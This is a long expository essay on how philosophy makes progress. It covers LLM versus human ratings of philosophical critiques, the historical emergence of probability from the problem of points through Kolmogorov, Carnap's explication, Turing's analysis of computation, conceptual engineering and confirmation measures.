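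Several raters scored 52 of the critiques separately, then spent seven to eight hours discussing their differences. Depending on the rater, first ratings differed from the final average by 0.08 to 0.13, and final ratings by 0.06 to 0.07. Only three large disagreements remained. On one critique, raters with opposite views about the conclusion largely agreed on how strong the critique was. The raters were a small group of collaborators, and a more varied group might agree less. Still, discussion brought them close to agreement on the quality of the arguments, even though the big questions those arguments concern have stayed open for centuries.

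GPT-5, the best model tested, differed from the final average by 0.17 on the same critiques, more than any rater's first attempt. Claude Opus 4 gave a score of 0.9 to the mistaken critique of Aunt Dahlia's argument. Letting models reason at length before answering made little difference, and sometimes made them worse. Cooper and colleagues suspect that companies train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers, and that it does not carry over to philosophy. If so, these models resemble Christiano's four-year-old, who gains little from extra time because a child that young doesn't know how to use it. Better models have since become available.

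### Moral reasoning and moral progress

Most people in many countries once accepted slavery, and most now condemn it. If reasoning caused this change, it would be one of reflection's greatest achievements. Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, argue that nobody knows whether it did. Their main target is a theory by Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell, in which people learn facts about a group, notice that they have been treating like cases differently, and revise their moral beliefs. Even this theory does not rely on reflection alone, because people must first learn new facts.

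Kumar and Campbell's experimental evidence comes from trolley problems, in which a person can save five people by sacrificing one. Participants rated diverting a trolley differently depending on whether they judged it before or after a case of pushing someone to his death. Kumar and Campbell take this as a sign that people try to be consistent. Rehren and Blunden point out that psychologists have other explanations, and that in one of the main studies the difference was only half a point on a seven-point scale. Many small changes could add up to a large one, but only if people reason about moral questions often and the changes last. Rehren and Blunden know of no studies that establish either.

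The historical evidence has different gaps. Suppose that over fifty years, people in a country came to know more about a minority and also became more accepting of it. The people who learned more may not be the ones who became more accepting. Acceptance may have come first and led people to seek contact with the minority, or rising prosperity may have caused both changes. Even if knowledge did change people's moral views, it may have worked through sympathy or guilt instead of reasoning. Historians would need repeated measurements of the same people to tell these possibilities apart, and Rehren and Blunden know of no past case with such data.

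Defenders of moral reasoning reply that pessimists often rely on weak studies and caricatures of reasoning. They cite reasoning's effects on charitable giving, gay rights and meat eating, and think it works best among people who trust and respect one another. The two sides disagree partly about what to call reasoning. Defenders include learning from what other people do or approve of, while Rehren and Blunden treat social conformity as a rival explanation.

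A better reply is that Rehren and Blunden examine only whether reasoning changed many people's minds directly. They set aside the possibility that a few people reasoned their way to a better view and the rest adopted it because of laws, social pressure or the prestige of those who held it. That would be enough for philosophical progress, which requires someone to find the better answer but not that most people accept it for the right reasons. Reflection may have produced the case against slavery even if something else persuaded most of the public.

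## How probability became a concept

Gettier and Frankfurt argued with concepts their readers already had, but people first had to form the concept of probability. People gambled with dice for thousands of years before anyone calculated how likely a result was, and philosophers discussed evidence for nearly as long without measuring its strength. The mathematics that changed this grew out of a practical question about money.

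### The problem of points

Suppose Anne and Bernard each put 32 coins into a pot. They have equal chances of winning each round of a game, and the first to win three rounds takes all 64 coins. They have to stop when Anne leads by two wins to one. The problem of points is how they should divide the pot.

Luca Pacioli, an Italian mathematician, proposed in a 1494 textbook that the players divide the pot in proportion to the rounds each had won, so Anne would get about 43 coins and Bernard about 21. Girolamo Cardano, a sixteenth-century physician and gambler, called this rule absurd, as Chivers recounts in *Rolling the Dice*, and looked instead at the rounds each player still had to win. Niccolò Tartaglia noticed that Pacioli's rule would give everything to a player who had won the only round so far, even if the game had a long way to go. He based his own rule on the size of the lead, but suspected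 that any division would give the players grounds for a lawsuit.

In 1654 a gambler, the Chevalier de Méré, asked Blaise Pascal how to divide the pot of an unfinished game. Pascal discussed the problem with Pierre de Fermat in letters translated as *Fermat and Pascal on Probability*. Fermat listed the ways the game could continue. Suppose the pot holds 64 coins, and Anne needs one more win while Bernard needs two. Two more rounds are certain to settle the game. If A is a round Anne wins and B is a round Bernard wins, the continuations are AA, AB, BA and BB, all equally likely. Anne wins the game in three of the four, so she should get three quarters of the pot, 48 coins, and Bernard the other 16.

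Another mathematician, Gilles de Roberval, objected to the method because the players would not play all these rounds. If Anne wins the next round, the game is over, so AA and AB are the same game. The real game can end in only three ways, A, BA and BB. These are not equally likely, because Anne has an even chance of winning at once. Treating them as equally likely would give her two thirds of the pot, which was Pacioli's answer. Pascal replied that the players could agree to play every round without gaining or losing by it, since rounds played after someone has won do not affect the result.

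Pascal preferred to work backward from the end. If Anne wins the next round, she takes all 64 coins, and if she loses, the score is two all and each player should take back 32. She is therefore sure of 32 coins and has an even chance of the other 32, so she should get half of those as well, which gives her 48. Pascal could then use this answer to work out her share in earlier positions. At two wins to none, the next round would leave Anne with either 64 coins or a position worth 48, so her share is 56. At one to none, it would leave her with either a position worth 56 or 32 coins, so her share is 44. Pacioli would have given her the whole pot in both cases.

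Pascal was delighted that his method and Fermat's agreed, and wrote that "the truth is the same at Toulouse and at Paris". A few weeks later he thought he had found a three-player game in which Fermat's counting gave the wrong answer. Fermat replied within about a month that Pascal had counted wins that came after another player had already won, and that both methods gave the same shares once those were excluded. Philosophers who disagree about free will have no comparable way to find out which of them is mistaken.

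### Expectation

The game can't end with Anne receiving 48 coins. She will get 64 or nothing, and 48 is what her position is worth before anyone knows which. This value is her expectation. To find it, one multiplies each possible gain by its probability and adds the results:

¾ × 64 + ¼ × 0 = 48.

Pacioli did not value positions in this way, so he could only reward Anne for rounds she had already won. Fermat needed the idea too, because counting that Anne wins in three continuations out of four does not establish that three quarters of the chances are worth three quarters of the money.

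Christiaan Huygens gave a reason for this in 1657, in a short treatise on games of chance. Norton (2022), in *Chance Combinatorics*, shows that the reasoning depends on symmetry, not on what happens over many games. Before the next round, Anne has equal chances of 64 coins and 32 coins. Suppose two other people each stake 48 coins on a coin toss and agree that the winner will take the 96 coins and give 32 to the loser. Each has equal chances of ending with 64 or 32, just as Anne does, and their game is fair because they are in identical positions. So 48 coins is a fair price for Anne's position too. Huygens extended the argument to someone with *p* chances of gaining *a* and *q* chances of gaining *b*, whose expectation is (*pa* + *qb*)/(*p* + *q*).

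### From counting chances to probability

Laplace credited Pascal and Fermat with founding probability theory. Shafer, in *Reviving Pascal's and Huygens's Game-Theoretic Foundation for Probability*, calls this story a patriotic legend. Norton argues that the two men's letters contained no new principle. The thirteenth-century Latin poem *De Vetula* had already given the correct number of ways three dice can fall, 216, and Cardano had stated the general rule that fair stakes are proportional to the number of chances on each side. In Norton's view, Pascal and Fermat applied an existing theory better than anyone before them.

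That theory had no single number for how likely something is. Two dice can make a total of six in five ways, and three dice can make it in ten. A six is still less likely with three dice, because they can fall in 216 ways and two dice in only 36. To compare the games, one has to divide the number of ways to make six by the number of ways the dice can fall, which gives 5/36 for two dice and 10/216 for three. Norton points out that anyone could have done the division, but that gamblers had no use for it, since they only had to compare chances within one game. In 1693 Samuel Pepys asked Isaac Newton which of three bets, each with a different number of dice, was the best. Newton answered by working out fair stakes for the games and comparing them.

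In *Ars Conjectandi* (1713), Jacob Bernoulli defined probability as a degree of certainty, measured as a fraction of complete certainty. He also proved the first version of the law of large numbers. If an event has the same probability *p* in each independent trial, then enough trials make it as nearly certain as anyone likes that the proportion of successes will be close to *p*. People could now estimate probabilities by counting outcomes, even when they couldn't work them out from symmetry, as with a die. Bernoulli imagined three hundred people of the same age and constitution as a man called Titius, two hundred of whom died within ten years. He thought it safe enough to conclude that Titius was twice as likely to die within ten years as to survive.

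### Bayes and Laplace

Bernoulli's theorem starts from a known probability and predicts what will happen in a long series of trials. Thomas Bayes, an English minister, worked on the reverse problem of how to learn an unknown probability from what has happened. His friend Richard Price published the solution in 1763, after Bayes had died. In modern notation, Bayes's theorem gives the probability of a hypothesis *H* in the light of evidence *E*:

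*P*(*H* | *E*) = *P*(*E* | *H*) × *P*(*H*) / *P*(*E*).

Here *P*(*H*) is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence came in, *P*(*E* | *H*) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and *P*(*E*) is the overall probability of the evidence.

Pascal and Fermat assumed that the players were equally good. Suppose instead that Bernard thinks there is a 50 percent chance that he and Anne are equal and a 50 percent chance that she is better, with a three-quarters chance of winning each round. After three rounds, a score of two to one in her favour has a probability of 27/64 if she is better and 24/64 if they are equal. By Bayes's theorem, the probability that she is better rises from 50 percent to 27/(27 + 24), or about 53 percent, so Bernard has learned very little from the three rounds.

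Bernard considered only two hypotheses. From 1774, Pierre-Simon Laplace considered every possible value of an unknown chance, from 0 to 1, and treated them all as equally likely at the start. He then weighted each value by how well it predicted the results so far and took the average. After *s* successes in *n* trials, this makes the probability of success on the next trial

(*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2),

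a formula now known as the rule of succession. Anne has won two rounds out of three, so her chance in the next is 3/5. If she loses it, the score is two all and the players' chances are equal again. Bernard therefore wins the game with probability 2/5 × 1/2, which is 1/5, and Anne's fair share rises to four fifths of the pot, about 51 coins. The rounds already played affect the division again, as they did for Pacioli, but now as evidence of how good the players are.

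### What probability did for Hume's problem

David Hume had asked how observed emeralds could make it rational to expect others to be green. Laplace's rule gives a definite answer. If someone has seen 98 emeralds and all were green, the probability that the next will be green is 99/100. Each further green emerald raises the probability, but it never reaches 1. Evidence can support a conclusion without guaranteeing it, as Stoljar points out, and Laplace's rule let people calculate how strong that support was.

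The rule does worse with general statements. After *n* green emeralds, it gives a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1) that the next *m* will all be green. After 98 green emeralds, the probability that the next 99 are all green is only one half, and for an endless series it is zero. The rule also assumes that each emerald has the same fixed chance of being green, whether or not anyone has observed it yet. That is close to assuming that the future will be like the past, and Hume argued that nobody can justify this assumption from experience without arguing in a circle.

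The philosopher Ian Hacking separated two problems here, as Daston explains in her essay on his work, *The History of Emergences* (2007). The analytic problem is how much the support for a hypothesis grows as confirming cases accumulate, and mathematicians from Bernoulli to Laplace made progress on it. The sceptical problem is whether observed effects give any grounds for inferring their hidden causes, and their mathematics does not settle it. Hacking also thought nobody could have posed the sceptical problem much earlier, because medieval philosophers expected to demonstrate causes with certainty, and Hume's doubts made sense only once people had the idea of inconclusive evidence that comes in degrees. If Hacking is right, the concept of probability helped create Hume's problem as well as answer part of it.

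### What a probability is

Laplace defined the probability of an event as the number of favourable cases divided by the total number of equally possible cases. He called cases equally possible when people are equally undecided about them. In 1889 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand showed that this definition can give contradictory answers. He asked how likely it is that a chord drawn at random in a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle.

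| How to draw a chord at random | Probability that it is longer |
|---|---|
| Join two random points on the circle | 1/3 |
| Choose a random point on a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles | 1/2 |
| Choose a random point inside the circle and make it the chord's midpoint | 1/4 |

Someone who knows only that the chord is random has no reason to prefer any of these methods. The rule of succession has the same weakness. Laplace treated all values of Anne's chance *p* of winning a round as equally likely. He could just as well have treated all values of *p*², her chance of winning two rounds in a row, as equally likely, which would have given a different rule.

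Philosophers and mathematicians have proposed several accounts of what probabilities are. John Venn took them to be frequencies in a long series of events. John Maynard Keynes and Carnap took them to be logical relations between evidence and a conclusion, while Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti took them to be a person's degrees of belief. Karl Popper thought they were physical tendencies. Even everyday statements can be interpreted differently under these accounts. As Daston notes, a forecast of a 70 percent chance of rain could mean that it rained on 70 percent of similar days in the past, or that the forecasters are 70 percent certain. Norton finds none of the modern accounts fully satisfactory, and thinks that within the games it was meant for, the gamblers' notion of equal chances is still the least problematic.

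Mathematicians found a way to continue without an answer. In 1933 Andrei Kolmogorov published axioms for probability. They begin with the set Ω of all possible outcomes and treat events as sets of outcomes. A probability function *P* gives each event a number, under three conditions:

1. *P*(*A*) ≥ 0 for every event *A*.
2. *P*(Ω) = 1.
3. If no two of the events *A*₁, *A*₂, … can happen together, the probability that one of them happens is *P*(*A*₁) + *P*(*A*₂) + ….

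In Anne and Bernard's game, Ω contains AA, AB, BA and BB. If each has probability 1/4, the third axiom makes Anne's probability of winning 3/4. But the axioms do not require the four probabilities to be equal, so somebody has to decide from other knowledge that the players are evenly matched. Kolmogorov defined *P*(*A* | *B*) as *P*(*A* and *B*)/*P*(*B*) if *P*(*B*) is not zero. Bayes's theorem follows because *P*(*H* | *E*) × *P*(*E*) and *P*(*E* | *H*) × *P*(*H*) both equal *P*(*H* and *E*).

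Daston observes that the axioms are consistent with reading probabilities as either degrees of belief or frequencies. The history therefore partly fits the departure view. Mathematicians took over the question of how to calculate with probabilities and agree on the answer, but philosophers still disagree about what probabilities are.

### Hacking and his critics

In *The Emergence of Probability* (1975), Hacking argued that the concept itself was new around 1660. The book's first chapter, *An absent family of ideas*, distinguishes two aspects of probability, the degree of belief that evidence warrants and the tendency of devices such as dice to produce stable frequencies. Hacking claimed that no substantial group of thinkers had deliberately grasped either before Pascal's time.

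In Daston's summary of Hacking's explanation, a "probable" opinion had once meant one approved by respected authorities. People relied on books and witnesses for this approval, and did not think of a thing as evidence in its own right. Physicians and alchemists, who could not prove their conclusions as philosophers hoped to, looked for signs that God had written into nature, and these signs came to count as another kind of authority. This led to the idea that one thing can be evidence for another, more or less strongly. Hacking accepted that sailors had always inferred bad weather from a red sky in the morning, but he thought they did so without having the concept of evidence.

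Garber and Zabell (1979), in *On the Emergence of Probability*, replied that ancient writers on rhetoric and divination already had this concept of evidence. Hacking later acknowledged the force of their claim. Franklin (2001), in *The Science of Conjecture*, added a large body of medieval material. Medieval jurists graded evidence and recognized half-proofs, and church lawyers who studied insurance and annuities learned a good deal about pricing risk. Franklin compares probability to visual perspective, because everyone sees in perspective but people took a long time to work out its principles. In the preface to a later edition, he cites experiments in which six-month-old infants were surprised when a box of mostly pink balls produced a mostly yellow sample. He sees the history of probability as people becoming conscious of something they already knew how to do.

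The critics have the stronger argument about evidence. If medieval judges were weighing half-proofs, the idea that evidence comes in degrees cannot have been new in 1660. But Franklin also writes that before then, people did not connect the study of dice and insurance with the strength of evidence. He found one exception, which Norton reports. In an unpublished work of 1647 or earlier, Roberval wrote that one should believe in a throw of ten with three dice rather than a four, because there are more ways to throw a ten. Bernoulli later generalized this connection by measuring belief and chance on a single scale. That step was a conceptual innovation even if both ideas were old, although theories of how concepts arise differ on whether such a combination is new.

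### Why it took so long

Poor notation does not explain the delay, at least for the problem of points. Pascal explained his solution to Fermat using ordinary sentences and a few subtractions. An anonymous fifteenth-century Italian manuscript, now in the Vatican library, already contained a solution to a more complex version, found by working backward from the end of the game. *De Vetula* shows that medieval writers could also count combinations correctly. Notation became important later, because Laplace's rule for averaging over every possible chance requires integral calculus.

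A lack of good data explains more. David (1955), in *Studies in the History of Probability and Statistics*, reports throwing many dice from classical times and finding nearly all of them biased, though not all in the same way. Norton cites a study of dice from the Netherlands in which nearly 90 percent of those made before 650 were visibly lopsided, compared with less than 40 percent of those made after 1450. People who played with lopsided dice had no equal cases to count. Even perfect dice would have made some differences very hard to notice. Galileo calculated that three dice total nine in 25 ways and ten in 27, and Norton estimates that a gambler would have had to record thousands of throws to detect the difference. Bernoulli's plan to extend probability to disease also depended on records of deaths, which John Graunt first analysed in 1662. But Pascal needed no records to work out that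 Anne should get 48 coins.

People also had little reason to be interested in probability. In a popular Roman game, players threw four knucklebones, and anyone whose bones all landed on different sides took the pool. A knucklebone is not equally likely to land on each side, but the game was fair because all the players followed the same rules. Norton, in *Lotteries, Bookmaking and Ancient Randomizers* (2022), argues that people could judge such devices fit for gambling without knowing any probabilities, and that a single theory covering all of them was not inevitable. Those who were interested often failed to pass on their results. *The Division of Stakes or The Problem of Points* notes that the early Italian manuscripts on the subject remained unpublished, and Cardano's book on dice appeared only in 1663, long after his death.

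Franklin attributes the delay mainly to the difficulty of making a vague concept exact, especially in a subject that seems vague by nature, though he adds that some mystery remains. Tartaglia's difficulty with the problem of points supports this view. He had the arithmetic and was interested in the problem, but he treated it as a dispute over how much a player deserved for being ahead. With more time he might have found better ways to reward a lead without asking what each player could expect if the game went on. Whoever wrote the Vatican manuscript evidently did ask this, so careful thought alone was enough to solve the problem. Yet able mathematicians then worked on it for more than a century without agreeing on a solution.

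## Replacing a vague concept with an exact one

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap thought that making vague concepts exact was among philosophy's most important tasks. He called the method explication and described it most fully in the opening chapter of *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). Explication can produce a new concept, but it is not obvious how much of this work people can do by reflection alone.

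### Carnap's four criteria

Carnap called the vague starting concept the explicandum and its exact replacement the explicatum. Before replacing a concept, people should use examples to make clear which use of the word they mean. For example, "true" can describe a sentence or a friend, and the logician Alfred Tarski's 1933 definition of truth covers only sentences.

Carnap illustrated the method with the concept of warmth. "Warm" sorts things into two groups with a blurred boundary, while "warmer than" puts them in order. Temperature gives each thing a number, which lets physicists state laws about how gases expand when heated. The new concept sometimes doesn't match the old one. On a winter's day, a metal railing feels colder than a wooden one at the same temperature, because metal draws heat from the hand faster.

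Carnap judged a replacement by four criteria:

1. Similarity: people can use the new concept in most cases where they used the old one, though considerable differences are allowed.
2. Exactness: the rules for using it are precise and connect it to other scientific concepts.
3. Fruitfulness: it helps people to state many general truths, such as scientific laws or theorems.
4. Simplicity: it is as simple as the other three criteria allow.

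Fruitfulness can outweigh similarity. People used to count whales as fish, but zoologists adopted a narrower concept that excludes whales because it let them say more about the remaining animals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* explains that all four criteria are matters of degree, and that a replacement can be better or worse for a purpose but never the single correct one.

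### What a human clerk can do

The most successful explication came before Carnap had named the method. Mathematicians had long used step-by-step methods, such as long division, that anyone can carry out with pencil and paper and without insight. In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for such a method to determine whether any given formula of basic logic is provable. They called this decision problem the main problem of mathematical logic and expected a solution.

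If a method had existed, a vague idea of what a method is would have been enough to recognize one that worked. Proving that no method exists is harder because it requires a statement about every possible method, including those nobody has thought of, and such a statement needs an exact definition of a method.

Alan Turing, a young Cambridge mathematician, supplied an exact concept of computation. The word "computer" then meant a person who did calculations for a living, and Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, asked what such a person can do. The clerk writes symbols on squared paper, but a long strip of squares would work just as well because the calculation never requires a second dimension. There can be only finitely many different symbols, because some of infinitely many would look too similar to tell apart. The clerk can also take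 in only a few squares at once, since nobody can see at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number.

Turing then divided the work into steps too simple to divide further. In each step the clerk changes at most one symbol or looks at squares a short distance away. The clerk's next step depends only on the symbols in view and the clerk's state of mind, and Turing assumed that only finitely many states of mind matter.

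A machine can imitate all of this. It has a tape divided into squares, it reads one square at a time, and it has a finite number of internal states in place of states of mind. A table tells it what to do in each state. This machine writes 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on for ever:

| State | Action on a blank square | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Print 0 and move right | 2 |
| 2 | Move right | 3 |
| 3 | Print 1 and move right | 4 |
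| 4 | Move right | 1 |

The machine skips every other square because Turing reserved those for rough notes, which harder calculations need.

Turing imagined a clerk who stops after every step and leaves a note explaining how to continue. The note replaces the clerk's state of mind, so a different person could do each step. This was his answer to the possible objection that a state of mind is too mysterious for a machine to copy. HCH also divides work among people who each contribute briefly, but unlike Turing's clerk, they are allowed to use insight.

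### Why Hilbert's problem has no solution

Turing showed how to encode any machine's table as a whole number. He also designed a universal machine, which can imitate any other machine when given that machine's table on its tape. This allowed him to ask which facts about machines a machine can compute.

Some machines produce digits for ever and others eventually produce no more. Suppose a machine D could tell which kind any given machine is. Turing used D to construct another machine, H:

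1. H goes through the whole numbers in order and uses D to pick out those that encode machines that produce digits for ever.
2. When H finds the *n*th such machine, it imitates it far enough to learn its *n*th digit, and writes that digit down.
3. H never gets stuck, because D always gives an answer and the machines H imitates always reach the digit it needs. H therefore produces digits for ever itself.
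4. H must eventually come to its own number. To find the digit it needs, it has to imitate itself up to the point where it writes that digit. But at that point the imitated H also has to imitate itself, and so on without end. H therefore gets stuck.

The last two steps contradict each other, so D cannot exist. Turing used this result to prove that no machine can determine, for every machine, whether that machine will ever print a 0. He then showed how to write, for each machine, a logical formula that is provable if and only if the machine ever prints a 0. A method for deciding which formulas are provable would therefore determine which machines ever print a 0. If Turing's machines can do everything that a clerk following rules can do, Hilbert's problem has no solution.

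### Why independent definitions agreed

Alonzo Church, a logician at Princeton, published the same answer to Hilbert a few months before Turing. Church (1936), in *An Unsolvable Problem of Elementary Number Theory*, wanted an exact counterpart for the "somewhat vague intuitive notion" of a function that people can calculate by a method. He offered two. A function is lambda-definable if people can obtain its values by repeatedly substituting expressions for one another in a certain notation. It is recursive if they can derive each value from a finite set of equations. For addition, two equations are enough:

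*x* + 0 = *x*,
*x* + (*y* + 1) = (*x* + *y*) + 1.

Church and his student Stephen Kleene proved that the two definitions cover the same functions, and Turing proved that his machines compute those functions too. Emil Post independently described a worker who moves along a row of boxes making and erasing marks, a model nearly identical to Turing's machine. Later definitions also cover the same functions. The claim that these functions include everything people can calculate by a method is now called the Church–Turing thesis.

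Agreement alone does not prove the thesis, since all the definitions could share a mistake. In the 1920s logicians studied a smaller class, the primitive recursive functions, which might have seemed to include every function people can calculate until Ackermann described an exception in 1928. Church was confident that nothing similar would happen again. In a letter quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and the Church-Turing Thesis*, he wrote that a counterexample would require "an utterly new principle of logic".

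Turing's analysis of the clerk persuaded people more than the agreement did, because it starts from what calculating involves. Kurt Gödel had called Church's proposal to use lambda-definability thoroughly unsatisfactory. He seems to have accepted the thesis only after he saw Turing's version, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997). Turing thought every argument for the thesis must ultimately appeal to intuition, and he later described the status of a closely related claim as "something between a theorem and a definition".

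### Reflection and existing logic

Turing's account of the clerk is armchair reflection. It uses no experiments and hardly any symbols, and anyone who had done long division could have followed it centuries earlier. The rest of his paper depends heavily on earlier work in logic. Nobody could have posed the decision problem before logicians had a formal system with exact rules of proof. Gödel had shown how to encode formulas as numbers, and the argument about H adapts one Georg Cantor had used to show that some infinite collections are larger than others.

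The timing also suggests that logic mattered. People had been calculating by rule for thousands of years, but Church, Turing and Post published within a year of one another. Post had worked out much of the theory in the early 1920s without publishing it, but formal logic had already developed by then. Without the decision problem, people had little reason to define a method exactly, just as gamblers had little reason to turn their counts of chances into probabilities.

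But the tools were not enough either. Gödel knew them as well as anyone, yet he said that he and his colleagues had not perceived the concept sharply before Turing. Hilbert and his collaborator Paul Bernays still assumed in 1934 that the decision problem had a solution. The question and most of the proof came from logic, but Turing arrived at the definition by thinking carefully about a familiar activity. Gödel then used Turing's definition to define a formal system in general, which allowed him to prove his incompleteness theorem in its general form.

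The definition covers working by fixed rules, and reflection may involve more than that. Turing described a sequence of digits that no machine can compute, but noted that people might still be able to work out any given number of them. After a while, they would need "an essentially new method" to continue. Gödel objected much later that Turing had ignored how a mind develops with use, so that the number of its possible states might grow without limit. This objection is weak against an account of clerks, who are supposed to follow instructions. But it is a good reason not to treat Turing's theorem as a limit on what philosophers could discover, unless someone shows that their thinking follows fixed rules.

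### Does explication change the subject?

P. F. Strawson, an Oxford philosopher, objected in 1963 that replacing a concept changes the subject instead of solving the typical philosophical problem. Suppose a woman wonders whether people ever act freely. A philosopher gives her an exact definition of a new property, "free*", and proves that many actions have it. She still does not know whether those actions are free in the sense she meant, and any explanation of how being free* is connected to being free will have to use her ordinary concept.

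Carnap replied that many philosophical problems arise only because ordinary language is vague or ambiguous, so we lose nothing when restating them precisely, even though the original problems may disappear. He also denied a sharp boundary between ordinary and constructed languages, since precise language developed gradually and people could grow up speaking something quite different from English. De Benedetto (2023) emphasizes another part of Carnap's reply, that a concept has to be exact only relative to a task.

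Whether Strawson is right depends on the case. Turing did not change Hilbert's subject, because Hilbert wanted a method that people could follow, and Turing had argued that his machines could carry out every such method. Temperature is enough to answer most scientific questions about warmth, but someone who asks whether a room is warm enough to sit in may also need to know about damp and draughts. Carnap's reply is weakest for problems such as free will. He would have to show that the problem comes from vague language, and many philosophers who work on it think it would remain however precise the language became.

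### How formal rules change reasoning

In 2017 the philosophers Catarina Dutilh Novaes and Erich Reck defended exactness by arguing that formal systems transform reasoning, in addition to saving effort as pencil and paper do. People tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe. Someone who applies a rule mechanically has less opportunity to do this, because the rule fixes each step whether or not she likes where it leads.

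Much of their evidence comes from simple prediction formulas. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed twenty studies that compared such formulas with trained professionals. In a typical study, counsellors predicted students' grades after interviewing each student for 45 minutes and reading a personal statement, test results and school records. A formula that used only the school grades and one aptitude test was more accurate than 11 of the 14 counsellors. Later research found that formulas did better than human judgment in about 60 percent of comparisons and equally well in the rest. One reason is that a formula always gives the same answer to the same case, while experienced radiologists who look at the same chest X-ray on different days contradict themselves about a fifth of the time.

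Dutilh Novaes and Reck acknowledge that these formulas are not explications. The formulas show that rules can correct familiar biases in prediction, but not that rules produce new concepts. The decision problem is a better example of a formal argument leading people away from a prior belief. In 1928 Hilbert and Ackermann wrote that they expected a systematic treatment of logical formulas to be possible. They deleted the sentence from the 1938 edition of their book because Church and Turing had proved otherwise.

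Dutilh Novaes and Reck also identify a tension between Carnap's criteria. A formal concept has to be faithful enough to the old one to be about the same thing. But it is most useful when it reveals something the old concept did not, so it also has to be different. They call this the paradox of adequate formalization. It resembles an older puzzle about definitions, in which a correct definition only repeats what people already mean, so an informative one must be wrong.

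Carnap avoids the older puzzle because he asks only for similarity, but he gave little guidance on how much similarity is enough. An anonymous reviewer suggested to Dutilh Novaes and Reck that this is an ordinary trade-off and not a paradox, which seems the better description. Zoologists gave up some similarity when they stopped counting whales as fish, and doing so involved no contradiction.

### Conceptual engineering

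Explication is an early form of conceptual engineering, which means assessing and improving concepts instead of only describing them. Newer work of this kind is often political and rarely formal. In 2000 Sally Haslanger proposed, roughly, that someone is a woman if others subordinate her because they see or imagine that she has female bodily features. She was asking which concept would be most useful for understanding and fighting injustice, not what most people mean by the word.

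Haslanger's definition implies that a female person whom nobody subordinates is not a woman, and that a fully just society would contain no women. She accepted this, but critics can repeat Strawson's objection, since many people who ask what a woman is are not asking about subordination. Her proposal shows that new concepts need not come from formal tools, because it came from argument and from facts about how societies treat people. A group that only reflected might therefore have had the method but lacked the facts.

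Herman Cappelen argued in *Fixing Language* (2018) that people have very little control over what their words mean. Meanings depend on things like how earlier speakers used a word, what experts believe and what the world contains. Most of these are outside any speaker's control, and nobody fully understands how they combine. Cappelen still thinks people should keep trying to improve their concepts.

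If Cappelen is right, philosophers who want to change the meaning of a word such as "woman" face a problem that Turing did not. Turing could define a machine without persuading English speakers to use the word "method" differently, and a small group of specialists can usually agree on a technical term. Cappelen's argument therefore applies more to spreading a better concept than to inventing one.

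### Models in philosophy

Timothy Williamson argued in 2017 that philosophers make progress by building models, much as scientists do. A model is a description deliberately simplified so that people can reason about it exactly. No market has perfectly informed buyers, but a model that assumes them can still help economists explain prices. Williamson thinks that philosophers have underestimated their progress because they look for definitions without exceptions and overlook their models.

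One of Williamson's best-known models of knowledge describes a woman who looks at a 20-metre tree and can judge its height only to within 2 metres. In the model, she knows whatever is true at every height within 2 metres of the actual one, so she knows that the tree is between 18 and 22 metres tall.

To know that she knows the tree is between 18 and 22 metres tall, she would have to know it at every height she cannot rule out. She cannot rule out 21 metres. If the tree were that tall, she could rule out only heights below 19 and above 23 metres, so she would not know that it was at most 22. So when the tree is 20 metres tall, she knows that its height is in the 18 to 22 metre range without knowing that she knows it.

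The model is false in several ways. Nobody has a perfectly fixed margin of error, and the woman in the model automatically knows every logical consequence of what she knows. These faults would refute a definition of knowledge, but someone who objects to a model has to offer a better one or show that the result depends on the simplification. This requirement avoids the endless repairs seen in the Counterexample Game, but it also makes a bad model easier to keep, because its defenders can dismiss almost any awkward case as outside its intended scope.

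### When rival replacements fit equally well

Carnap's main project was to explicate confirmation, the relation between a scientific hypothesis and evidence that supports it. He found that people use the word in two senses. Evidence *E* confirms a hypothesis *H* absolutely if *P*(*H* | *E*) is above some threshold, such as 90 percent. It confirms *H* incrementally if *P*(*H* | *E*) is greater than *P*(*H*). A medical test result that raises the probability of a rare disease from 0.1 to 2 percent confirms the disease incrementally but not absolutely.

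Carl Hempel showed that several plausible principles about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. Replacing the vague concept of confirmation with two exact ones, absolute and incremental confirmation, removes this absurd result, because some of the principles are about the first and others about the second.

It is harder to know what to do when two exact concepts both seem to replace the same vague one. People often ask how much a piece of evidence supports a hypothesis. They could measure this by the difference between the probabilities before and after the evidence, or by their ratio:

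| Hypothesis | Before | After | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 10% | 9 points | 10 |
| B | 50% | 90% | 40 points | 1.8 |

Hypothesis B gained more support by the first measure, and hypothesis A by the second. Both measures are exact and simple, and they always agree on whether the evidence supports a hypothesis at all. The ordinary idea of support is too vague to determine which measure to use.

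Carnap met the same difficulty with probability itself. In 1950 he still hoped to define a single logical measure of how strongly evidence supports a conclusion. Two years later he described an infinite family of them. For a property that each thing either has or lacks, such as being green, the probability that the next thing has it after *s* cases out of *n* is

(*s* + λ/2)/(*n* + λ),

where λ is a number that determines how slowly people learn from experience. Setting λ to 2 gives Laplace's rule of succession, and with it the 99/100 for another green emerald after 98. Setting it to 10 gives 103/108, or about 95 percent.

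Some values of λ are clearly bad. If λ is 0, a single green emerald makes it certain that the next will be green. But 2 and 10 both fit the ordinary idea that more green emeralds make another more likely, and they give equally exact and simple rules. Gödel praised Turing's definition because it does not depend on the choice of formal system, which he thought was a rare achievement. With induction, the choice of λ does matter, and people have to make it outside the system, by arguing about how quickly it is reasonable to learn from experience.

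## Discoveries that changed questions about time, mind and morality

A group that only reflected might eventually have developed probability theory and Turing's machines, but it could not have measured the speed of light, tested what blind children recognize after surgery or recorded activity in a living brain. People now use results like these in arguments about time, the mind and morality. As Chalmers observed about pain and brain activity, such arguments usually also need a bridging premise, which does not come from the laboratory, to connect the finding to the philosophical conclusion.

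### Time and the present

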